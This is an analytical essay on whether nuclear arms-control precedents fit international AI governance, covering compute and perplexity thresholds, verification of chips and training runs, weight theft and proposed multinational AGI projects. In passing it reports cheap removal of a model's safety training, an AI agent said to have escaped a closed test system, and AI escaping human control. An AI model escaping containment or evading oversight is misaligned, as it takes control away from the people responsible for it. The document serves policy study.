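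This reply holds only while the most dangerous models need the largest data centers. The 5,000 smuggled chips would draw perhaps seven or eight megawatts, close to the figure for the 1960 plant. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A smuggler would still lack Anthropic's methods and the computing power for experiments before a final run. But the disclosure weakens the assumption that frontier training always takes enormous computing power. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or splitting training across many sites removed the need for huge clusters.

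### Copying a model

URENCO's black-box plants and the 1993 deal over rocket engines for India both depended on keeping a design secret from the customer. Even when secrecy failed, copying the technology took time. After Khan took the centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to buy or make thousands of precision parts and then learn to run the centrifuges.

Stolen model weights need no such work. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief needs suitable chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it. Running a model also gets cheaper quickly. Gomes cites a Stanford report that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

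The developer's safeguards would not stay in place for long either. In 2024 experiments that Gomes describes, Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a leading intelligence service would require a higher level.

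A defender of the nuclear comparison can point out that atomic secrets also leaked. In another study covered by Hatz, Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the wartime bomb program to argue that key ideas in AI would escape even security as tight as Los Alamos's. Someone who steals a model also gets only a fixed copy, which falls behind as others improve, and doesn't learn from it how to train the next one. These are good reasons to think theft would not always decide a race, but a thief who wanted to use one dangerous ability would need only one copy.

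Copying also makes a promise to disarm much harder to check. In 2026 American and Iranian negotiators discussed sending Iran's enriched uranium to another country, after which Iran would no longer have it. A government that handed over model weights could keep a copy, and its rival might never find out. Any agreement that requires one side to give something up first, as the Baruch Plan did, would therefore be riskier for the other side if the first side were giving up model weights.

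### A threshold without a physical scale

The American consultants of 1946 tried to separate safe nuclear activities from dangerous ones. Later negotiators could draw that line with a number, as the 2015 Iran deal did by capping enrichment at 3.67 percent. The choice of 3.67 percent was political, but enrichment is a physical measure, and enriching uranium to weapons grade takes as much separative work today as it did in 1960.

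Governments have tried to use training compute in the same way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The compute needed for a given result keeps falling, unlike the separative work needed to enrich uranium. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes this as rising "software efficiency", meaning that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement fell to a third each year (to use an invented rate), a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the European threshold.

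Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, acknowledge that better methods would soon make any fixed compute threshold out of date. One of them works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier training. They suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier ones with less compute, and they note that the European Commission can already update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Such updates might work inside one jurisdiction, but between rivals each revision would reopen negotiations, and the side with the more efficient methods would have reason to resist.

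Limiting what AI models can do, rather than what goes into them, is also difficult because tests of their abilities become less useful as models improve. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model answering correctly could hardly score much higher, and companies stopped reporting the results.

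### The perplexity proposal

In late November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that might last longer. It is called perplexity, and it shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (pretraining). If the text has N words, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i before seeing it, then:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

L is the pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. (Models actually predict fragments of words, called tokens.)

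On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary with the same title). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, a limit on perplexity would still catch it, but a limit on compute would not. An employee of the evaluator METR made this point in a reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though he was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

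Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that companies under a pretraining cap could use the waiting time to find better training methods and would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

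Training after pretraining can add a lot of capability. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models with published weights improved about 52 percent as much per year at constant perplexity as the best such models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, which might improve faster if a cap pushed all their effort into later training.

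Companies could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and sometimes it would be unclear whether a change in training was a trick at all. Pachocki himself had listed the difficulty of comparing companies as a problem, but Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve it fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

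Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while companies waited at the limit, their researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them on the largest models. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit rose or if it broke the limit. For a rival, these unused methods would resemble Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, which made breakout faster, but unlike uranium they could not be weighed. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal as a start, especially if it also limited research on training methods.

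Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes thought their essay was a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. That seems too harsh for an opening offer, and two competing companies had now published figures that they normally keep secret. But the companies are more partners in the same country's industry than rivals in the sense used here. A foreign government would want to know who had measured the perplexity and whether there was a better, undeclared model.

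### What outsiders can check

Trusted checks mattered for both Euratom and the Iran deal. By late 2026, researchers had proposed many ways to check AI development, but few had been through anything like a field trial. The table separates what exists from what would have to be built.

| What a rival would check | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | Export licenses, customs checks and prosecutions, which smugglers sometimes evade | A unique identity for each advanced chip, a shared registry and random audits |
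| What a data center is doing | Outside estimates of its size and power use | Regular usage reports and surprise inspections |
| Whether chips obey a limit | Chips that can confirm their own identity and approved software | Chips that refuse to join a run above the limit, or stop working without a renewed license |
| Whether a training run was as described | Trials on models much smaller than frontier ones | A proof for a frontier model that reveals no secrets |
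| How capable the models are | Test results and loss figures that companies choose to publish | Independent measurement that rival states accept |

Belfield describes a proposal for data centers in which an auditor would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run could not solve the puzzle in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing. This would address the complaint, once made by centrifuge operators, that inspectors learn too much. The method would not detect chips missing from the auditor's list.

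Proofs about training runs have a similar gap. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector could repeat a few short stretches to see whether the declared data and code produced the same result. Such a test could show that the developer had described the run accurately, but it could not rule out a second run somewhere else, just as checks on Iran's declared sites did not reveal the secret ones.

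Limits built into the chips would be stronger, but Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that mechanisms involving hardware changes are the least ready. Gomes favors chips that confirm what they are running and acknowledges the problem of older chips. A large number of older chips would already be in use when any such scheme began.

Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in a 2023 study reviewed by Hatz. He argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. URENCO's history partly supports him, since six countries took only about three years to agree on how inspectors could enter centrifuge halls without learning the design. But those countries already knew what an illegal rearrangement of the pipes would look like. Data center inspectors would need a similar agreement on what a forbidden training run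 looks like.

Data centers also hold more that their owners want to protect than nuclear sites do. A nuclear site reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, while one data center may hold customers' records, a company's most valuable models and military work. Pachocki wrote that publishing even a loss curve gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

### The pace of change

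Diplomats could spend years negotiating a nuclear agreement because uranium did not change in the meantime. AI models do change, and one measure of their progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much it would grow over some nuclear timetables if that rate continued.

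| Nuclear timetable | Length | Growth in AI time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, from agreement to the start of its limits | 6 months | About 3 times |
| Time the NPT allowed for negotiating safeguards and putting them into force | 24 months | About 100 times |
| NPT, from the first American draft to taking effect | 55 months | About 40,000 times |

The last row is not a forecast, because public models could already do tasks of up to about 27 hours, and multiplying that by 40,000 would give a task of more than 500 working years. The measure would have lost its meaning long before then. But even within six months, a limit that negotiators wrote for one kind of model could end up applying to a very different one. The rate of progress has also changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its capability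 index rose almost twice as fast as before.

An agreement does not have to predict the technology if it gives someone the power to revise the rules, as the consultants of 1946 wanted. Belfield accepts that the nuclear regime took decades, and thinks an AI regime could also grow in small steps from reporting rules and national testing bodies. That plan was reasonable in 2024, but at the pace of AI progress METR measured in 2026, it depends on governments either moving much faster than they did on uranium or slowing development first.

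### Companies and commercial value

Governments ran most of the nuclear programs that worried their rivals, so a government that signed an agreement could usually carry it out. Private companies lead AI development, and some publish their models' weights, which no government can recall once others have downloaded them. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American chip restrictions, published the weights of a reasoning model that it claimed could rival the best American ones.

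URENCO is the best evidence that private ownership does not have to prevent government control, because three governments could give its companies binding orders. Belfield estimated that rules for frontier AI would need to cover only five to ten of the world's largest companies. The difficulty is political will, because a government can promise a rival only what it is prepared to impose on its own companies. The American reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months.

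AI's commercial value makes it harder to share or pause. ITER was easy to share partly because nobody expected to sell fusion power for decades, and there was never a civilian market for bombs. AI already earns money, so a pause has an immediate cost. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed test system, and that OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost". In their essay, Altman and Brockman still praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

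Uranium enrichment had a commercial market too, and the profits helped hold URENCO together. States can also offer a commercially valuable technology in a bargain, as the NPT did with peaceful nuclear energy. AI could cause a similar dispute over who gets the benefits. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud data centers with AI chips. Countries without them may see limits on publishing model weights as a way to keep them permanently as customers, which is how Argentina and Brazil saw fuel banks.

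### Disagreement about the danger

Everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. According to several of the studies Hatz reviews, governments have no comparable shared understanding of the danger from AI. Some people fear that AI will escape human control, some fear what a rival will do with it, and others think both fears are exaggerated.

The Baruch Plan failed, however, even though the United States and the Soviet Union both knew how dangerous the bomb was. Each concluded that it needed one. The later NPT depended on a narrower agreement that fewer countries should have the weapon. Two rivals could reach a similarly narrow agreement on AI without settling how dangerous it is in general.

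There may be a better basis for agreement between rivals than there was in 1946, because a badly controlled AI system could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals, while a bomb does not act by itself. Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build better successors with nobody in charge. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. These company statements do not bind any government. Sharing AI safety methods also has a risk that nuclear safety mostly lacked. Hatz summarizes a mathematical model in which Stafford and colleagues found that safety work can increase the total danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

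### Military value that may not level off

A country that can destroy its attacker even after a surprise strike gains little from another hundred warheads. This made arms control less dangerous, because a rival would not win a war by hiding a few weapons.

The advantage from AI may not level off as it did with nuclear weapons. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could grow into a larger one, and the leading state could use it for cyberattacks, intelligence and new weapons at the same time. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a state stands to gain by cheating, the higher the chance of catching it must be. AI could therefore require stricter checks than nuclear weapons did, even though the methods for checking it are weaker.

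The advantage from having more nuclear weapons did not level off immediately either. In 1946 a handful of them mattered enormously, and the balance came only when both sides had forces that could survive an attack. Those forces still exist, so a country with much better AI would still face its rival's missile submarines unless the AI helped to find or disable them. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about this possibility. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, but it cannot be ruled out in the future.

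Probably the most serious difference is that every rival that accepted a nuclear program would have been in a tolerable position if the arrangement had collapsed. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whom Hatz cites, doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would be.

### Hatz's defense of the comparison

Hatz argues that nuclear history offers lessons for AI despite these many differences. Some of the 43 studies she reviewed look for institutions to copy, but she says the comparison also has uses that do not require the two technologies to be alike.

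Some researchers borrow nuclear concepts such as deterrence and breakout to describe exactly where AI differs from the nuclear case. MAIM, for example, replaces retaliation with sabotage. Others look for warnings, and a difference between the two technologies can be a useful finding. Researchers who asked whether the IAEA's methods would work on software concluded that they mostly would not, and several turned to chips instead. Still others cite the 1946 proposals as proof that serious people once considered giving up a national monopoly, which makes similarly drastic ideas for AI easier to discuss.

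Hatz's argument is convincing about warnings, which only require that somebody understand why an arrangement worked or failed. It is weaker about imagination, since the boldest nuclear proposals were also the ones that rivals refused. Her sample also favors her conclusion. She included only works that used a nuclear case to draw lessons for AI and left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a case closely, so most of the writers she reviewed had already decided that the comparison was worth making. She also cautions that AI is changing so quickly that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one.

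## Would rivals accept the AI projects modelled on these precedents?

Most plans for an international AI project come from Western researchers, who borrow ideas from nuclear agencies and Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. These researchers usually explain in detail why the United States and its allies would join, but say less about why China, the state most likely to fear such a project, would tolerate it.

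China would probably ask the same questions about each plan that the Soviet Union asked in 1946: what it would have to give up first, what it could check, what it would get, and what position it would be in if the arrangement collapsed. The table gives rough answers for four plans.

| Plan | What China gives up first | What it can check | What it gets | If the plan collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
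| MAGIC (2023): one world project and a ban on all others | Its largest training runs, at the same time as other members or after them | Other members' compliance, by methods still to be worked out | Membership and a share of the benefits | Behind whoever has the most chips |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026): a US-led project that others may join | Its largest training runs, while the project's continue | Very little | Profits and use of some models; chips too, if it joins | Probably far behind |
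| Middle-power partnership (2025) | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps another supplier | About where it was |
| Inspection agency, chip treaty and allied project (2024) | Nothing at first, but it stays cut off from advanced chips | What the allies choose to share, perhaps with inspections later | A possible way to buy chips again | Behind, but with its own program |

### One project and a ban on all others

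*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent of the 1946 plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Under the proposal, only one secure facility in the world would be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. Member governments would order cloud companies to refuse jobs above that limit, and would withhold AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that did not sign or did not comply.

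The facility would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the best available at the time, and build more powerful ones only after making these safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments.

A monopoly would simplify policing, as it would have under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose. China would also get better terms than Baruch offered the Soviet Union. It could be among the project's champions. Hausenloy and colleagues thought the ban might begin with the United States and a few other countries stopping their own advanced work before any treaty. The leading country would then stop first, unlike in the Baruch Plan. That would reassure China, but it would be very hard to win support for it in Washington, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately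 set political feasibility aside.

MAGIC deals less well with the possibility that the arrangement fails. The American consultants of 1946 wanted to spread plants among several countries, but MAGIC would put the most advanced work in one place or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. A neutral location would make it harder for a superpower to seize the facility, but a spy could still copy the models. The country with the most chips, probably the United States, could then run and improve the copies fastest.

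Secrecy would also make it harder to reassure rivals. Scientists would know only their own part of the work and could go to prison for revealing it. This would help prevent theft, but a Chinese scientist at the facility might be unable to tell Beijing whether the Americans there were following the rules. The consultants of 1946 had counted on engineers from different countries to learn what was going on by working side by side.

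The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a global treaty that would put the most dangerous AI under an international body. China now has more to give up than it did in 2023, when a few American companies were well ahead of everyone else and a general halt might have looked to Beijing like a way to stop the gap from growing.

### Intelsat and the separate Soviet system

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a commercial precedent. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI.

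The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites. In the early 1960s the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and a way to win over developing countries. Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a global network with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat to own it. The network's first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

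The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, but it needed some allied support for important decisions. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the new agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

Forethought is right that Intelsat worked well for its members. But Intelsat is much weaker evidence that a similar project could win over a rival, because one of its main purposes was to outdo the Soviet Union. Votes depended on international telephone traffic, so the Soviet Union would probably have had few if it had joined. In 1971 it launched a separate system, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

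The United States could tolerate Intersputnik because a second satellite network did not harm the first. But if an AI project were meant to avoid a dangerous race by securing a monopoly, even a small second project in China would be harder to tolerate.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turned the idea into a draft treaty. The author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to test.

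The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half of the data centers. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

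China would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the US would refuse to include it. But the draft encourages China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. China could then choose among three positions.

| China's position | What it would have to do | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Later member | Invest in the project and follow its rules | A share of profits, some votes and the right to buy advanced chips |
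| Non-member "in good standing" | Train nothing above 10²⁷ operations without permission, and avoid cyberattacks and other aggression against members | A smaller share of profits, paid use of some models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty |
| Not in good standing | Nothing | No AI-related trade |

### How China might object

The Soviet disputes over the Baruch Plan and the NATO missile fleet suggest what Chinese negotiators might say about these terms. China is in a stronger position to refuse than the Soviet Union was in 1946, since it has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry of its own.

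China would probably object first to the order of concessions, because it would halt its largest training runs while the project's runs grew. The members would not have to settle permanent terms until five years after they had developed AGI, or 2045 if that came sooner. By then China might have little left to bargain with. Forethought argues that the project needs a clear lead so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and that outsiders would share in the gains. The plan could be amended so that the project limited its own runs for as long as China did, with an independent body checking both sides before either limit changed. The American and Iranian draft of October 2026 used a similar sequence. But under this amendment, the project would lose much of its intended lead.

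China would also ask who controlled the data centers and the models. Under the draft, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that the United States could not take the models for itself. China would have neither protection, even as a member. The United States and the other founders would together have 67 percent of the votes, just enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require, so they could make those decisions without China even if it bought every share on sale.

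In 1963 Dobrynin feared that the owners of the NATO fleet would later change the rules on who could fire its missiles. China could have the same fear about promises that a group of American allies could reinterpret by vote. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single government to abuse its power, and suggests rules to stop the AI from being loyal to any one country. This may satisfy Canada, but Beijing is unlikely to trust Japan, which invaded China in the 1930s, as a neutral guardian of part of the AI's weights.

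Giving China a switch of its own seems unrealistic, because China could then shut down services that other countries depended on. A narrower veto might be possible. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after all the parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. If China were one of those parties, it could stop the project from getting further ahead but could not turn off existing models. The United States would surely demand the same veto over Chinese runs. Nobody has yet built such a system for frontier training.

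Inspection would be another problem. To stay in good standing, China would have to show "verifiably" that it had kept below the limit, but the draft gives China no way to check the promise about its sovereignty. Inspectors might also learn which data centers would be worth attacking, as Soviet leaders feared about their own secret sites in 1946. Forethought defends the project's secrecy as a way to stop outsiders from stealing the weights and building unsafe systems with them. That is a good reason, but it would not reassure China. The project could follow the model of Euratom's 1973 agreement by keeping its own records of chips and training runs and having an outside agency that both sides trusted verify them. The same rules would apply to Chinese sites.

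China's most serious objection would be that the project's members could decide it was no longer in good standing, and it would then lose its AI trade after years without frontier training. Forethought would answer that the alternative is worse, since countries outside a purely American project could end up with no influence. That argument is much more persuasive to a government that expects to lose the race than to one that thinks it can keep up.

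The limit of 10²⁷ operations is also less strict than it looks. It is about fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4, and better methods now let developers do more with the same computing power, so China could probably keep a strong program and remain in good standing. But the project would then not have a monopoly. The draft also lets the project change the limit as methods improve. An amendment could require China's consent before the limit was lowered, and let China keep enough chips and staff to resume work if the deal failed. Keeping them would leave China in a tolerable position after a failure, but would also let it break out faster.

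With all these amendments, the plan would look less like Intelsat and more like an arms control treaty between two separate projects. China might accept that, but the United States would lose the monopoly that gave it a reason to join. Forethought tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". Chinese officials can read that too, just as Soviet officials could read the reassurances to Americans in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. China would probably do no more than tolerate the plan under its original terms, and only while it had its own program to fall back on.

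### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that would leave both the United States and China outside. It is for countries that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot afford a frontier program alone. The blueprint argues that these countries can currently either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners could restrict, or use less AI and fall behind.

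The members would pool chips, data and staff at a few main sites. They would pay partly in kind, as ITER's members do, and license the results to one another. Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to bring many of these researchers home.

Computing power is the larger problem. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them, according to data in the blueprint. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and each group could devote all its chips to a single run of 10²⁷ operations, the run would take:

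- 27 days in the United States
- about four months in China
- about a year in the rest of the G7

The European Union plans to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips. Adding those chips to the G7 total would cut the time needed from a year to about 50 days, but other users would also want them, and frontier AI will have advanced by then.

This plan requires only that the United States and China not interfere, so URENCO is a better precedent for it than the Baruch Plan. The United States could easily obstruct it. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power means, in practice, American chips, and that their plan for European sites assumes continued access to them. China has less control over the project's supplies and might even welcome a group that wanted to depend less on the United States. But many of the likely members are American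 allies, and the blueprint promises them stronger armed forces, so China might suspect that the United States would end up with the results.

The partnership would probably meet the least resistance of the four plans, mainly because it would start well behind. It would be harder to tolerate if it reached the frontier, because it would then be a third competitor in the race, and the blueprint proposes no inspections that would show either superpower what it was doing. It would also have to share trade secrets among its members, so its security, like URENCO's, would depend on its most careless member government.

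### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

Belfield proposes combining several institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, exporters would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The United States, its allies and leading companies would eventually carry out most of the largest training runs together.

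China would probably be outside these projects at first. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

He still thinks the chip treaty would improve China's position. The export controls he describes cut China off from advanced chips entirely, while the treaty would give it a way to regain access. That is a real reason to join, but China would have to open its data centers to an agency it did not belong to before it could buy any chips. The Soviet Union never faced that problem with the NPT because it helped write the treaty and had a seat on the IAEA's Board.

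China would also remain dependent on chip exporters after it complied. Belfield sees an advantage in chips going out of date too quickly to stockpile, because exporters could punish a violation by stopping sales. To Beijing, this would look like Iran's experience with Western fuel suppliers, and China seems unlikely to give up its own chip industry in return for imports that could be cut off.

The argument for the allied project is more original. Belfield thinks China would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a group than from the United States alone, because American leaders would find it hard to secretly involve allies and companies in such a plan. The partners would also have to tell one another when each training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. They could share some of this information with China, along with edited versions of their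 safety assessments, and might later allow inspections.

Euratom gives Belfield's argument some support. Its other members monitored West Germany, which helped reassure Moscow once the IAEA also had a role. But those members feared West Germany and could deal with it as equals. American allies in East Asia, by contrast, rely on the United States for their defense, and Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners.

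Adding allies could make the project more alarming to rivals, as it did with the NATO fleet. Belfield includes Japan and Taiwan among the possible partners. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and would probably object more to an American project with a Taiwanese partner than to a purely American one.

### China's own proposals

Chinese proposals begin from the complaint that a few rich countries are keeping AI for themselves. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and United Nations discussions about an international institution. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Those objections would apply to the allied projects that Forethought and Belfield want.

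In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. It would help developing countries get AI technology and would coordinate rules and standards. This could appeal to governments that do not want to be permanent customers of the United States. Belfield thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent his chip treaty.

The United States would be the worried rival here, with its own reasons to refuse. It would have to give up its chip controls, one of its main advantages, early in the process. Neither Chinese announcement explained how foreign inspectors could check what China did with the chips. Gromyko's 1946 offer would likewise have removed the leader's advantage before anyone knew how inspection would work.

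But the United States would risk less than it did in 1946. Washington could not recall the chips it had sold, but it could stop selling new ones, and the old ones would lose their value within a few years. A version that released chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, would be easier to defend in Washington. China might see this version as essentially the same as Belfield's treaty unless it helped run the inspections and American data centers also had to admit inspectors.

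### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments have agreed on much less than any of these plans would require. Their firmest commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Some later ones are based on what officials said afterward.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Texts from both governments |
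| AI incidents, September | To set up a channel for communicating about them | Texts from both governments |
| Military AI, November | That humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | An American official's account |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | To establish them for AI safety | Press reports, without details |

The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the two AI commitments in three sentences. The American text is almost the same, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but it promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November and refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese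 text does not use it. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about agreements that only one side has described.

Neither text defines an incident or requires a government to report one. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the channel could help officials explain that the break-in was an accident. The channel would not show either side what the other was building.

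Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one official's account, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

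The evidence for an agreement on guardrails is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports one but gives no terms. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same talks mainly as a disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asking for AI to stay under human control. They had taken similar positions in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). It is also unclear whether officials held the AI dialogue's November session.

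The United States and China were probably able to agree on the September commitments because these require so little. Neither country has to stop a training run, admit an inspector or share a model, and if the dialogue ended, each would be about where it was before. The chip controls have a much larger effect on China's AI program and are not part of the bargain. The United States tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the improvement in relations.
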